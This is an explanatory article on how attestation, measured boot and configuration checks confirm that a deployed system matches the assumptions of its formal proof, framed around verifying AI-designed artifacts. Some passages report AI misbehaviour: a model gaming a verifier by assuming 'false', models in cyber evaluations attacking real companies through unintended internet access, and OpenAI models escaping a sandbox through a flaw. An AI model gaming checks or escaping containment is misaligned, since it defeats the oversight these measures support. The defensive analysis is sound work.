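# Attestation and runtime checks that a deployed system matches the environment its proof assumed

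## What a proof assumes about the machine and its surroundings

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or design behaves as required. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs tried, a proof covers every input and sequence of events allowed by a mathematical description of the program and its surroundings. However, the actual machine, its settings and the equipment around it may differ from that description. Attestation and runtime checks are techniques for detecting such differences. In attestation, a computer produces signed evidence of the software it has loaded, and another party compares that evidence with what it expected. A runtime check monitors the running system and raises an alarm, or hands control to a simpler system, when the behaviour leaves the range that the proof covers.

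These techniques matter more when nobody has reason to trust the author of the program. Suppose operators cannot tell whether a very capable AI system's work is safe to use. They could accept a program or design from it only if it comes with a formal proof of safety, which a simple program then checks. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) presents provable safety as the only path to controllable advanced AI. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) doubts that such a filter would help much, since nobody knows how to verify most of what people want from a powerful AI.

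Small versions of the arrangement already exist. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote every proof and every line of code, including about 87,000 lines of Rust. A human reviewed the statements of what the code should do, but no human reviewed the code or the proofs. Each product comes with a manifest listing what its user must still trust. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) reports that one person, directing a few AI agents for five weeks, went from application code to a processor design submitted for manufacture, again without human review of any proof.

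Such projects shift trust from the AI to the program that checks the proof, the statement that the proof establishes, and the conditions under which that statement applies to a physical machine. Philipp's threat model leaves out attacks on the hardware, the operating system and the machine that builds the software. No party outside the agents' environment has yet signed the manifests and tied them to a particular binary, the file of machine instructions that runs.

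### Specification, environment model, proof and assumption

Call the program or design that the AI delivers together with its proof the *artifact*, and the AI system that produced it the *designer*.

The *specification* is a precise statement of what the artifact must do or must never do. Proving that the artifact meets its specification cannot rule out errors in the specification itself. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, a page by the group that verified the seL4 operating-system kernel, warns that a formal proof establishes exactly what its authors stated, which may not be what they meant. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines to fuel starvation while its other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers shared the job of pumping fuel between the tanks, and the one judged healthier sent the commands. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, explains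 that both had known faults and that the healthier one could not put its commands on the data bus, so correct commands never reached the pumps. Rushby traces the problem to the requirements, so proving that the software met them would not have prevented the failure.

The *environment model* is the mathematical description of the machine and its surroundings that the proof refers to. For an ordinary program, it specifies what each instruction does and how memory behaves. For a program that controls a physical process, it also includes equations for that process. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) note in *ModelPlex* that any model of a physical system necessarily deviates from the real one, and that the proved properties carry over if the real system fits the model.

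A *proof* is a chain of steps, each permitted by a fixed rule of logic, that leads from the artifact and the environment model to the specification. Because the rules are fixed, a small program called a *proof checker* can check every step, even if the designer who wrote the proof was careless or hostile.

An *assumption* is a condition that the proof takes as given and that must be true of the deployment for the result to apply. Rushby writes the whole arrangement in one line:

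A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

Here S is the system or its design, R is the requirement, A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions, and ⊢ means "proves". The proof checker confirms that S and the assumptions together prove R, but it does not check whether any of the assumptions is true of a particular machine in a particular building.

Every added assumption makes the proof easier and the result weaker. If the assumptions contradict one another, any R follows. Philipp cites an academic project in which a language model learned to get its programs past the verification tool by inserting the assumption "false". People therefore have to read the assumptions to the left of the symbol as carefully as the conclusion to the right. Hickey's working rule is that a theorem may depend on conditions it does not prove, but whoever states the theorem must name each condition and say whether someone will prove it later or it belongs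 to another discipline, such as semiconductor physics.

Once an assumption is explicit, Rushby suggests treating it like any other claim by asking what evidence supports it, what would make it false, what would happen then, and whether the system can check it while running. On a Boeing 777 near Perth in August 2005, the unit that feeds air and motion data to the autopilot restarted while two of its accelerometers were faulty, but the restart procedure assumed that at most one would be. The autopilot then responded to essentially random inputs, and the aircraft made a series of wild excursions. Rushby judged that checking the assumption directly would not have been feasible, because a system cannot always tell which of its parts are faulty. Rushby expected violated assumptions to become the main source of failure in certified software, but based this forecast on experience with a few serious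 incidents, not on a count of failures.

### From the model to the world

Rushby's line is still a statement in logic. The step from there to a working system has a formula of its own, in a survey by Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*. In slightly changed notation, let w be the real system, e the conditions it meets in operation, M the model, and D the data and other material that the engineers used at design time. An *abstract guarantee* Ĝ is a property of the model and the design material, such as "the simulated car never leaves its lane". An *operational guarantee* G is the matching property of the real system in its real conditions. An assumption A is a statement about all four things together, because it links the real pair to the design-time pair. The rule that transfers the guarantee is then:

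(M, D) ⊨ Ĝ and (w, e, M, D) ⊨ A ⇒ (w, e) ⊨ G

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". If the model satisfies the abstract guarantee, and the assumption is true of this pairing of model and world, then the real system satisfies the operational guarantee. A proof establishes only the first condition, so someone has to establish the second by other means.

If A is false, the real system may still behave safely, perhaps because the situation at hand does not depend on A, but the proof no longer gives a reason to expect it. Rushby would therefore let the response to a detected violation range from a log entry to immediate recovery.

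Li and colleagues also require an assumption to be both satisfiable (true in some deployments) and falsifiable (false in others). They discarded statements that the environment behaves reasonably, because nothing could count as a violation. An assumption needs the same property to be checkable, because a check must have a possible violation to detect.

Some assumptions are stated in the theorem, while others are built into the model. For example, a bound on a delay can be written as an inequality and included among A₁ to Aₙ. The assumption that the processor executes instructions as its manual describes is usually built into the model, so a reader who studies only the theorem will miss it.

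In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) treat an AI agent as a source of arbitrary commands and prove that the software layer between the agent and the outside world allows only the effects that a policy permits. The theorem places no conditions on the AI. To apply it to a running system, they add the condition that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the interface in the model. A flaw in the operating system or the hardware that opens another route makes this condition false. The theorem remains valid, but it doesn't cover the agent's actions on that route.

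Li and colleagues examined 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that sense and control physical processes, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They labelled each assumption with one or more subjects. Modelling accounted for 53.8 per cent of the labels, external constraints for 19.0 per cent and physical conditions for 18.7 per cent. Sensing and perception together made up only 8.5 per cent, and they were scarce even in support of safety guarantees, where the controller depends on what it can measure. Accurate sensors seem to have been an unstated assumption in many papers. Assumptions about neural networks were rare relative to how often neural networks were used. Many safety results held only from certain starting states, and the papers often expressed uncertainty as a fixed bound without a probability.

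One paper in the survey gives a more usable condition. Its safety proof holds if at most m of every n consecutive measurements go missing, for fixed m and n. A simple counter can check this during operation.

The percentages describe how academics write, so they are weak evidence of how deployed systems fail. Li and colleagues sorted the assumptions by hand, and they concede that their largest category, system abstraction, may include cases that belonged under sensing or neural networks. They also left out research on security and real-time scheduling, so their figures are a poor guide to how well the field as a whole states its assumptions about tampering and timing.

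### The published assumptions of seL4

The correctness proof of the seL4 microkernel comes with a careful list of assumptions. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine all the software that runs on it. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, used a method called refinement to prove that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code follow an abstract specification of its behaviour. The specification describes what each request to the kernel does, a second description adds the data structures, and the C code is the third level. They proved that each level behaves only as the level above it permits. They wrote, "Verification can never be absolute", and assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct.

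The list of assumptions has since become shorter. On some processors, an automatic tool now verifies the output of the compiler and linker, so users need not trust those programs. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, this holds if whoever builds the kernel uses the correct compiler settings, so the proof still depends on configuration. The remaining assumptions fail in different ways, so it helps to consider them separately.

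On ARM processors, about 340 lines of the kernel are assembly code that handles kernel entry, kernel exit and direct hardware access. If the entry code saved a register wrongly, the verified C code would start from a state that the proof does not cover.

The boot code, about 1,200 lines, loads the kernel and brings it into its first consistent state. Klein and colleagues report that around 80 per cent of the properties they proved concern preserving invariants, which are conditions that remain true after each step if they were true before it. If the boot code left an invariant false at the start, the proof that each step preserves it would not show that it holds later, just as an induction fails without its base case.

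The proof assumes that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it runs within its operating conditions, such as a processor's temperature and supply voltage. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the proof's predictions no longer apply. The proof also does not model caches or the translation lookaside buffer, a small store of recent address translations. If the kernel mismanaged that buffer, an outdated entry could let a program keep using memory that the kernel had already taken away.

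The kernel uses virtual memory to protect itself from user programs and to protect user programs from one another, and the team fully verified this use. But virtual memory also affects how the kernel reads its own memory. For those reads, the team proved a set of conditions that it believes to be sufficient, but the proof checker would not detect a condition the team had overlooked.

Direct memory access, or DMA, lets a device such as a network card read and write memory without going through the processor. The proof assumes that such devices are absent or well behaved. A badly programmed card could overwrite the kernel without contradicting the proof, because the fault would not lie in the kernel's own instructions. A developer on the seL4 mailing list confirmed that the kernel does not enforce the absence of DMA and in general cannot, so whoever deploys the system has to check this condition.

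The assumption about side channels matters only for the proof that secrets do not leak. A side channel reveals information through something other than the program's intended output, such as the time a computation takes. The proof covers the storage channels inside the kernel but not timing. The developers know that the assumption is false in general, since the model leaves out some channels. A program that measures response times might obtain a secret without contradicting the theorem.

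Two assumptions are more basic than all the others: that the axioms of the logic are consistent and that the proof checker works. The seL4 page considers both very unlikely to fail and advises readers to worry about the physical assumptions first. That seems right for Isabelle/HOL, the proof system used for most of the work, because only a small part of it has to be trusted. The advice is less reassuring for the step from C code to binary, which relies partly on a solver called Z3. The page itself rates Z3 below Isabelle/HOL, and Philipp has since found soundness defects in five solvers, including Z3, and in three proof checkers. Nothing suggests that these defects affected the seL4 proof.

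A list like this one is valuable because people deciding whether to trust a kernel can investigate a few specific assumptions instead of thousands of lines of code. The list does not establish whether any of those assumptions hold on a given machine.

### A water tank and its six assumptions

A much smaller example lets us follow each assumption with numbers. An AI designed a controller for a water tank whose level x must stay between 0 and m = 10 units. The controller reads the level, sets a net inflow f (negative when the tank drains), and acts again after at most ε = 1 second. In the environment model, the level changes at the rate f and nothing else affects it. The level cannot fall below 0 because an empty tank has nothing left to drain, so the danger is overflow.

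The artifact follows one rule. At each decision it chooses a flow with

f ≤ (m − x)/ε

After t seconds the level is x + ft. If f is zero or negative, the level does not rise. If f is positive, then t ≤ ε gives x + ft ≤ x + fε ≤ m. The next decision therefore starts with a level in the permitted range, and the same argument applies. At level 7, for example, the rule allows an inflow of at most 3 units per second, and an inflow of 3 fills the tank in one second.

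The proof is correct. Whether it protects a real tank depends on six assumptions:

1. **The running binary is the proved one.** After a mistaken upload or a deliberate substitution, a different program is in charge, and it may set any flow at all.
2. **The settings are the proved ones.** If the configuration file gives m as 12, the controller at level 7 may choose an inflow of 5, and a tank that holds 10 units overflows after 0.6 seconds. The starting level belongs here too, since the argument needs a first reading inside the range.
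3. **Nothing alters the code after loading.** An attacker, or a faulty device with direct access to memory, could overwrite the rule while the copy on disk remains correct.
4. **The controller wakes on time.** With an inflow of 3 from level 7, a delay of half a second beyond ε would take the level to 11.5.
5. **The processor computes correctly.** The permitted inflow of 3 is 011 in binary. One flipped bit turns it into 111, which is 7, and the level heads for 14.
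6. **Sensor error and flow disturbance stay within stated bounds.** The simple rule leaves no room for either. Suppose that the reading can be wrong by up to s and that the true inflow can exceed the chosen one by up to q. The controller then needs the stricter rule f ≤ (m − reading − s)/ε − q. With s = 0.2 and q = 0.1, a reading of 7 allows an inflow of 2.7. In the worst case the true level is 7.2 and the true inflow 2.8, which again gives exactly 10. A sensor that reads 0.5 too low breaks the bound, and the level can reach 10.3.

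In Rushby's notation these are A₁ to A₆, the controller is S, and R is the requirement that x stay between 0 and 10. Assumptions 4 and 6 appear in the theorem as inequalities and assumption 2 as constants, so an engineer can see from the theorem which quantity to compare with which number. The theorem doesn't show what to check for assumptions 1, 3 and 5, which concern whether the computer beside the tank is running S at all. The proof checker would return the same result if all three were false.

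## Matching the deployed code and settings to those in the proof

The first two assumptions about the water tank are that the computer runs the proved program and uses the proved settings. The *appraiser*, either a person or a program on a separate machine, checks these assumptions. It compares what the deployment shows with a *reference value*, the setting or hash that a correct deployment should show. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and for practical purposes any change to the file changes the hash. Most of the work is in finding out which hash to expect, since comparing two hashes is easy.

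### From source code to binary

Suppose the AI wrote the controller in C and proved that the C code always respects f ≤ (m − x)/ε. The processor runs a compiled binary, and two versions of a compiler will often produce binaries with different hashes from the same source. A faulty compiler can also produce a binary that breaks the rule. The appraiser therefore can't get an expected hash from the proof about the source alone. Someone must first show that a particular binary also respects the rule.

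To extend their proof from the C code to the compiled binary, the seL4 developers proved a further theorem about the binary. Trustworthy Systems' *The L4.verified project* places a representation of the binary, written in the proof system HOL4, at the bottom of the kernel's stack of proofs. One tool translates the machine instructions into a logical description of their effects. Another exports the C code to a simple graph language, keeping the meaning that the correctness proof gave it. Each node in that language updates variables, chooses a branch or calls another function (Kocsis, 2022, *Verifying the seL4 Core Platform*). Automatic solvers then try to show, function by function, that the two descriptions agree on every input. If they succeed, everything already proved about the C code also applies to the binary.

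This method, called translation validation, checks the output of a single compiler run, not the compiler in general, so the developers must repeat it for every new build. According to seL4's overview of its proofs, the tool works if the kernel was compiled with moderate optimisation, and support for more aggressive levels was still under development. Optimisation merges functions, unrolls loops and reorders instructions, which makes it harder to match the binary to the source.

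The seL4 project's pages are inconsistent about where this theorem applies. The overview claims it for the ARM and 64-bit RISC-V versions of the kernel, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* also includes RISC-V. But seL4's *Verified Configurations*, the list intended for people choosing a build, lists binary correctness for only one board, the ARM-based Sabre Lite. The list may be incomplete, or the RISC-V result may not apply to the current build. An appraiser should rely on the narrower claim or run the tool again on the exact file that will be deployed. The hash of a file that passes is a sound reference value. A kernel rebuilt with a newer compiler needs its own check, even if the source is unchanged.

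### Reproducible builds

Most programs have no proof that covers their compilation. A weaker alternative is a *reproducible build*, in which anyone using the same source, tools and instructions gets the same file, bit for bit. Ordinary builds often differ for trivial reasons. The compiler may record the build time or a folder name, or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. Developers have to remove each source of variation to make the build reproducible.

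With a reproducible build, the operators of the tank can compile the proved source on their own machine and ask a second organisation to do the same. If the two hashes match, the operators can use that hash as the reference value without trusting whoever supplied the binary. A substituted program, or one altered on a single build machine, would have a different hash.

Matching hashes from separate rebuilds show that the binary came from this source by way of this compiler, but not that the compiler preserved the source's meaning. If the compiler turns "less than or equal" into "less than" or drops a comparison, every party that rebuilds the controller will get the same faulty file and the same hash. Binary verification would catch the dropped comparison. Reproducible builds complement binary verification by letting a customer recreate the file that passed it instead of relying on the supplier's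 claim.

### The same kernel with different proofs

A kernel such as seL4 has many build options, and a program called the preprocessor includes or removes parts of the source code according to those options before the compiler starts. In *Which code is verified?*, a post on the seL4 forum, Anna explains that the proof covers the preprocessor's output for one particular combination of options. Every function in that output either has a proof, has an explicit assumption in place of a proof, or is never called by the kernel.

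Anna's post also describes a simple way to check whether a change to the source affects the input to the proof, by generating the preprocessed file before and after the change and comparing the two. This needs part of the build environment but no proof tools. A reply in the same discussion warns that the verification tools also process much of the start-up code, although nobody has proved anything about that code. A function's presence in the file therefore doesn't show that it was verified.

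The published list shows how much depends on the choice of configuration. In the table, *functional correctness* means the C code follows the kernel's specification. *Integrity* means programs cannot change data without permission, and *confidentiality* means they cannot read it without permission. The *fast path* is a separate, optimised route through the kernel for common operations.

| Configuration | Hardware | Proved properties |
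|---|---|---|
| ARM | Sabre Lite (i.MX 6) | Functional correctness with fast path, integrity, confidentiality, binary correctness, system initialisation |
| ARM, floating point on | IMX8MM-EVK | Functional correctness with fast path |
| ARM with hypervisor mode | Tegra TK1, Odroid XU4 | Functional correctness with fast path |
| ARM with real-time extensions | i.MX 6 (Sabre Lite) | Design level only; C code in progress |
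| 64-bit ARM | Tegra X2 | Functional correctness with fast path; integrity in progress |
| 64-bit RISC-V | HiFive | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality; fast path in progress |
| 64-bit RISC-V with real-time extensions | HiFive | Design level only; C code in progress |
| 64-bit x86 | PC | Functional correctness without fast path |

An engineer who moves a product from the Sabre Lite to the IMX8MM board keeps the same processor architecture but loses four of the five properties. Staying on the Sabre Lite and turning on the real-time extensions loses even more, because the proof for that option does not yet extend to the C code. In both cases, people would still ordinarily say that the product runs "the verified kernel seL4".

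No configuration on the list covers debugging interfaces, the kernel's start-up code, or the hardware unit that translates addresses for devices. The general proof assumes that devices with direct memory access behave well, and the address-translation unit is the usual way to confine one that doesn't. Turning the unit on may well make the system safer, but it means relying on code outside the proof.

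seL4's page on the strength of its proofs reports no functional correctness defects in verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, the developers found defects in mature unverified configurations, including the multicore version and the x86 virtualisation extensions. In verified configurations, they found small defects in each kind of code that the proof leaves out. The project counted its own defects, and unverified features such as multicore support may be harder to write. Still, these results are good evidence that an appraiser should ask for the configuration by name.

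### A proved starting state

A correct kernel can also start in an insecure configuration. seL4 controls access through *capabilities*, tokens that each give their holder certain rights over one object, such as a region of memory or a message channel. If the start-up software gives one program a capability to write into another program's memory, the kernel will correctly allow the writes. The integrity theorem therefore requires that isolated components have no write access to each other. The confidentiality theorem applies only between the domains of the kernel's domain scheduler, not between arbitrary threads.

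Checking such an arrangement by eye is impractical for all but small systems. *Formally Verified System Initialisation* (Boyton, Andronick and colleagues, 2012) mentions a system with 3,500 objects, 3,600 capabilities and 2,500 lines of handwritten set-up code. The paper instead starts from a formal description, written in a language called capDL, that lists every object and who holds which rights over it. In its small example, two programs named Alice and Bob share one channel. The description gives Alice only the right to write to the channel and Bob only the right to read from it.

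A program called the system initialiser reads the description and builds the arrangement. It creates the objects, duplicates the capabilities that it will later hand out, and sets up virtual memory. Then it fills in the control data for each thread, distributes the capabilities, and starts the threads. Boyton and colleagues proved a theorem about this procedure. Slightly simplified, it is:

{ valid_boot_info(b, spec) } init_system(spec, b) { ∃φ: φ is injective, and for every object o in spec, φ(o) is set up as spec describes }

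If the condition in the first braces is true before the initialiser runs, the condition in the last braces is true afterwards. The term spec is the capDL description, and b describes the free memory and other resources available at start-up. The function φ pairs each name in the description with a real object in the kernel. "Injective" means that no two names refer to the same object, so Alice's private memory cannot also be Bob's. The theorem also requires the description to be well formed.

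The formal model is only 400 lines, but its proof took about 8,100 lines, plus 10,500 lines about the kernel calls that the initialiser makes. In 2012 the proof left out scheduling and some types of capability, and Boyton and colleagues listed the proof for the initialiser's C code as future work. The theorem's precondition relies on b, which the boot process supplies. No verified configuration covers the kernel's own start-up, so b comes from unverified code.

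The main benefit for an appraiser is having a single document to compare the deployed system against. The seL4 Core Platform, a small operating system built on the kernel, goes further. Kocsis explains that one description file and the program binaries completely specify a Core Platform system, and that its programs, channels and memory permissions never change while it runs. Two proofs were still to come in 2022: that the initialiser establishes this structure, and that no later kernel call can change it.

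For the water tank, the controller may read the level sensor and write to the valve, and a logging program may read the controller's records. Nothing else may write to the valve. If a maintenance tool could also write to it, the tool could open the valve between two of the controller's decisions, and the tank could overflow even though the controller followed its rule. The proof doesn't cover this case because its environment model has only one source of commands.

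### Checking the settings

Few systems have an initialiser with a proof. For the others, and for numbers such as the tank's capacity, the appraiser can follow a simple procedure.

1. List every setting that the proof mentions, including those built into the environment model. For the tank these are the capacity m = 10, the longest interval between decisions ε = 1, the sensor error s = 0.2, the flow error q = 0.1, and the access rights just described. The hash of the binary and the compiler options behind it go on the same list.
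2. Convert the deployed settings to *canonical form*, in which each configuration has exactly one spelling. The values 10, 10.0 and 1e1 become the same number, every quantity gets a unit, and each default value appears explicitly.
3. Compare each item with its reference value.
4. Refuse to start on any difference, any missing item and any setting that is not on the list.
5. Repeat the comparison on a schedule and after every change.

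The second step can miss a mismatch if the appraiser and the controller read the same file differently. If a configuration file gives m twice, first as 10 and then as 12, the appraiser's software may keep the first value while the controller uses the second, and the comparison still passes. It is safer for the appraiser to write the canonical file itself and for the controller to accept no other, so that both work from the same text.

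Strict comparison sometimes rejects a harmless setting. For example, a controller with m set to 9 would keep a 10-unit tank safe, since it would stop filling earlier. But the proof covers only m = 10, and the appraiser should not have to work out during appraisal which deviations are harmless. If operators want to choose lower values, someone can prove the theorem for every m up to 10, and the reference value can then be a range.

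The fourth step matters most for unknown settings. Suppose a new version of the controller's software accepts an option called "fast fill", which did not exist when the proof was written. A check that looks only at m, ε, s and q would pass with the option on. Refusing every unknown setting will cause some needless stoppages, and operators under pressure will want to replace the refusals with warnings, but then each unknown setting they allow adds an assumption that nobody has examined.

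The last step is to guard against *configuration drift*, the gradual departure of a system from its approved settings through repairs, updates and temporary changes that nobody reverses. An engineer might set ε to 0.5 while testing a faster timer, then put the old timer back without resetting ε. At level 7 the simple rule would allow an inflow of 3/0.5 = 6, and after a full second the level would be 13. A check at installation would have passed, and a daily check may find the error too late, because the tank overflows in half a second. The comparison should therefore also run before every restart and before the controller accepts any new file.

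These steps cover most of the tank's first two assumptions. Binary verification or a reproducible build supplies the expected hash for assumption 1, and the list supplies the expected values for assumption 2. The steps don't cover the starting level, which is a physical property of the tank and isn't recorded in any file. The controller can measure the level before it first opens the valve and start only if the reading is at most 9.8, which allows for a sensor error of 0.2.

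### Test environments that were not isolated

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that an environment used for cybersecurity evaluations had differed from its description in one important setting. These evaluations measure a model's skill by having it attack a simulated network. They involved no formal proof, but the case for running them safely also relied on an assumption about the environment, that the simulated network had no connection to the internet.

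Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) is the fullest of these accounts. Anthropic told its Claude models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environment, which the outside company Irregular had built, had live internet access. Anthropic attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two companies and reports that neither knew of it. It began a review on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed a case of its own, and searched 141,006 evaluation runs. It found three incidents involving six runs, the earliest known at that point dating from April.

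Irregular's tests for Meta and Google reportedly had the same fault, unintended internet access. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for inadvertently giving a model this access, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports Google's confirmation that Irregular ran the May test of its Gemini model. In Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Irregular said the model should not have had internet access, but access was unintentionally available. Google said it had worked with Irregular on changes to the testing process.

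A direct check would have taken little effort. Before each run, a script on the model's machine can try to connect to several outside addresses, and the run should not start if any connection succeeds. Anthropic lists carefully validating every internet path among the measures that would have helped. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks evaluators to block all outside connections by default, except to the model's own interface, and to verify this before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model under test search the environment for ways out beforehand, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment.

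The same post also recommends that evaluators write "you should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "you do not have internet access". An instruction remains valid whatever the network settings are. The statement about access presents an assumption as a fact, and when it was false, it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a second false assumption. The company's engineers chose a name for a fictional company and believed it matched no real one, but a real internet domain had that name. They usually check for such overlaps, but the check missed this one. Irregular notes that people register new domains all the time, so a name that was free when the engineers designed a test may be taken when it runs. Because the surroundings can drift in this way while the test stays the same, Irregular now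 proposes to review each evaluation again before every run. Looking up the name again would help only if the original lookup had become outdated or had been careless. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complains in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that the company implies three different causes for the overlap and does not settle on one.

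Irregular says that all its customers' disclosures trace back to the same issue in one evaluation scenario. If so, these cases are closer to one configuration failure that affected several customers than to several independent failures, and we can infer little from them about how often such errors happen. However, Anthropic also found various misconfigurations in its own internal test environments, so the problem was not confined to one supplier. None of those misconfigurations led to a compromise outside the test environments.

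In OpenAI's better-known case from July, by contrast, its models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. A comparison of settings might have found nothing wrong, because the intended settings could have matched the approved list exactly.

### Missing settings and unreliable reports

A comparison cannot find a difference in a setting that is not on the list. For example, the valve on the water tank may have its own computer, with a scale factor that converts commands into flow. If a technician sets that factor to 1.5, the controller's command of 3 at level 7 produces an inflow of 4.5 and a level of 11.5 after one second, even though every value in the controller's file is still correct. The only way to learn that the valve belongs on the list is to go through the environment model term by term and ask what determines each quantity in the real plant. A later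 change to the plant can cause the same problem. If someone installs a tank that holds 8 units, the file still contains the proof's value of 10, and the comparison passes.

Anthropic ran into a version of this problem when it investigated its own incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 9 September 2026) reports that the July search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company noticed them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. It then stopped relying on its idea of which tests could have been connected and scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds for signs of internet access, finding no further case of similar severity. Widening the list to include things nobody suspects takes a lot of work, but it is the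 only remedy for an incomplete list that does not depend on somebody remembering the missing item.

The other weakness is that the appraiser often gets the settings from the system it is checking. Suppose the tank controller read m = 12 from its settings file at start-up, and an engineer later corrected the file to 10. A check of the file passes, but the running program keeps using 12 until it restarts. The appraiser could query the program for its current value, but a faulty or malicious program can report 10 while using 12.

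Organisations that depend on a supplier's account are in a similar position. While its audit was still under way, Irregular stated that no issues remained active. Woodward objected that an outside reader could not test anything in Irregular's report, which gave no dates and no criteria for confirming the improvements. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that every evaluation produce a receipt, much as software teams record which version ran, with which configuration, and who approved it. A customer could then find out months later whether a run had used a faulty set-up. Such a receipt would have shortened Anthropic's search considerably. But if the evaluator's own software writes the receipt, it will list the configuration recorded in that software, even if the actual set-up was different. In these cases, the people running the tests wrongly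 believed that the network was closed.

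## Measured boot and remote attestation

A program that uses the wrong settings can still report the right ones, so the appraiser needs a record that the program didn't write and can't change. *Measured boot* creates one while the computer starts. Each piece of software hashes the next before running it and stores the hash in a separate chip. In *remote attestation*, the chip signs the stored values and the computer sends them to the appraiser.

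The chip is usually a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM). Nearly every business laptop and server has one, according to Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, a 2026 blog post by an engineer who has deployed measured boot more than once.

### Recording the boot sequence

When the tank's computer powers on, it first runs its firmware, the software built into the main circuit board. The firmware loads a boot loader, which loads the kernel, which loads the controller and its settings file. Before each handover, the running software computes a hash, called a *measurement*, of whatever it is about to start.

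The software sends the measurement to a register in the TPM. It can't write a value of its choice there, because the TPM allows only one way to change a boot register, an operation called *extend*:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. The register starts at zero and returns to zero only when the machine restarts. If m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the measurements of the boot loader, the kernel and the controller with its settings, the register passes through three values:

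R₁ = H(0 ‖ m₁)

R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ m₂)

R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ m₃)

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so in this example H multiplies the old value by 31, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. The approved measurements are 412, 087 and 655.

| Boot sequence | After one measurement | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved: 412, 087, 655 | 412 | 859 | 284 |
| Altered kernel: 412, 088, 655 | 412 | 860 | 315 |
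| Last two swapped: 412, 655, 087 | 412 | 427 | 324 |

A small change to the kernel's measurement changes every later value. Swapping two measurements also changes the result, even if the computer loaded the same files.

This toy function has a weakness that a real hash must not have. An attacker whose altered kernel has brought the register to 860 can work out that a final measurement of 624 would return it to 284. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a value for SHA-256, which current TPMs support. Chips built to the older TPM 1.2 standard use only SHA-1, which is vulnerable to collisions (two different files with the same hash). Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay therefore recommend TPM 2.0 in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*. Collisions would be especially useful to a dishonest designer, who could write both files, submit the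 harmless one for checking and install the other.

If an attacker replaces the boot loader, the firmware measures the replacement before running it. The replacement can then start a malicious kernel and send the TPM the hash of the approved one, but it cannot remove its own measurement from the register.

Nothing measures the first code to run, so the check has to assume that this code works correctly. A component trusted in this way is called a *root of trust*. Fedorkow and colleagues leave its protection to the manufacturer, who might store it in read-only memory or require a signature on every update.

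By convention, most of a TPM's even-numbered registers hold measurements of code and the odd-numbered ones hold measurements of the related settings, so changing the settings doesn't change the code's register. The tank's operators could likewise measure the settings file separately from the controller. Either way, the kernel must hash the same copy of the settings it gives the controller. If the controller read the file from disk again later, someone could change m from 10 to 12 after the kernel had hashed it.

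### The event log

The final register value can show that a boot differed from the approved one, but not how. One register may combine thousands of measurements, and nobody can run a hash backwards to recover them. The computer also keeps an *event log*, which lists and describes each measurement in order. The appraiser repeats the extend operation on the listed measurements and compares the result with the register. In the toy example, a log of 412, 088 and 655 leads to 315. If the register also contains 315, the log is accurate and the kernel is the part that changed.

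The hashes in the log need no protection of their own, because editing any of them would break the log's match with the register. The hash chain doesn't cover the descriptions, as Unmitigated Risk points out, so an attacker can relabel an entry without affecting the register. An appraiser should therefore identify the approved kernel by its hash and ignore its description. Even an unaltered log is rarely enough to understand every measurement, according to the documentation for Dasharo, a firmware project.

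The appraiser also needs a policy for entries that are unusual but not clearly wrong. Fedorkow and colleagues give the example of a computer that started from a removable drive. Some administrators would treat this as a security violation, while others would recognise it as their own recovery procedure.

### Measured boot and secure boot

Measured boot records the software a computer loads but never blocks it. If the kernel is malicious, the boot loader records its hash and starts it anyway. With *secure boot*, the firmware checks the boot loader's signature against a list of trusted public keys and refuses to run the boot loader if none match. The boot loader and the kernel can apply the same rule to the software they load.

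However, a signature shows who approved a file, and the same person may have approved many versions. Suppose the company once signed a controller package with m set to 12 by mistake. Unless someone has since revoked that version, secure boot will accept it. Measured boot will also let it start, but the measurement will differ from the reference value, and the appraiser will detect the mismatch.

A remote appraiser can't tell from secure boot alone whether someone has turned it off. Measured boot helps here because register 7 of the TPM usually holds measurements of the keys and settings that secure boot used, so the appraiser can check those too.

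Measured boot does not stop the wrong program from running, so something else must keep that program from doing harm until the appraiser has examined the record. For the tank, the valve must stay closed until then.

### Why the order of measurement matters

In measured boot, each layer measures the one above it, starting from the bottom. Rowe's *Confining Adversary Actions via Measurement* proves what an attacker must do to defeat measurements taken in this order.

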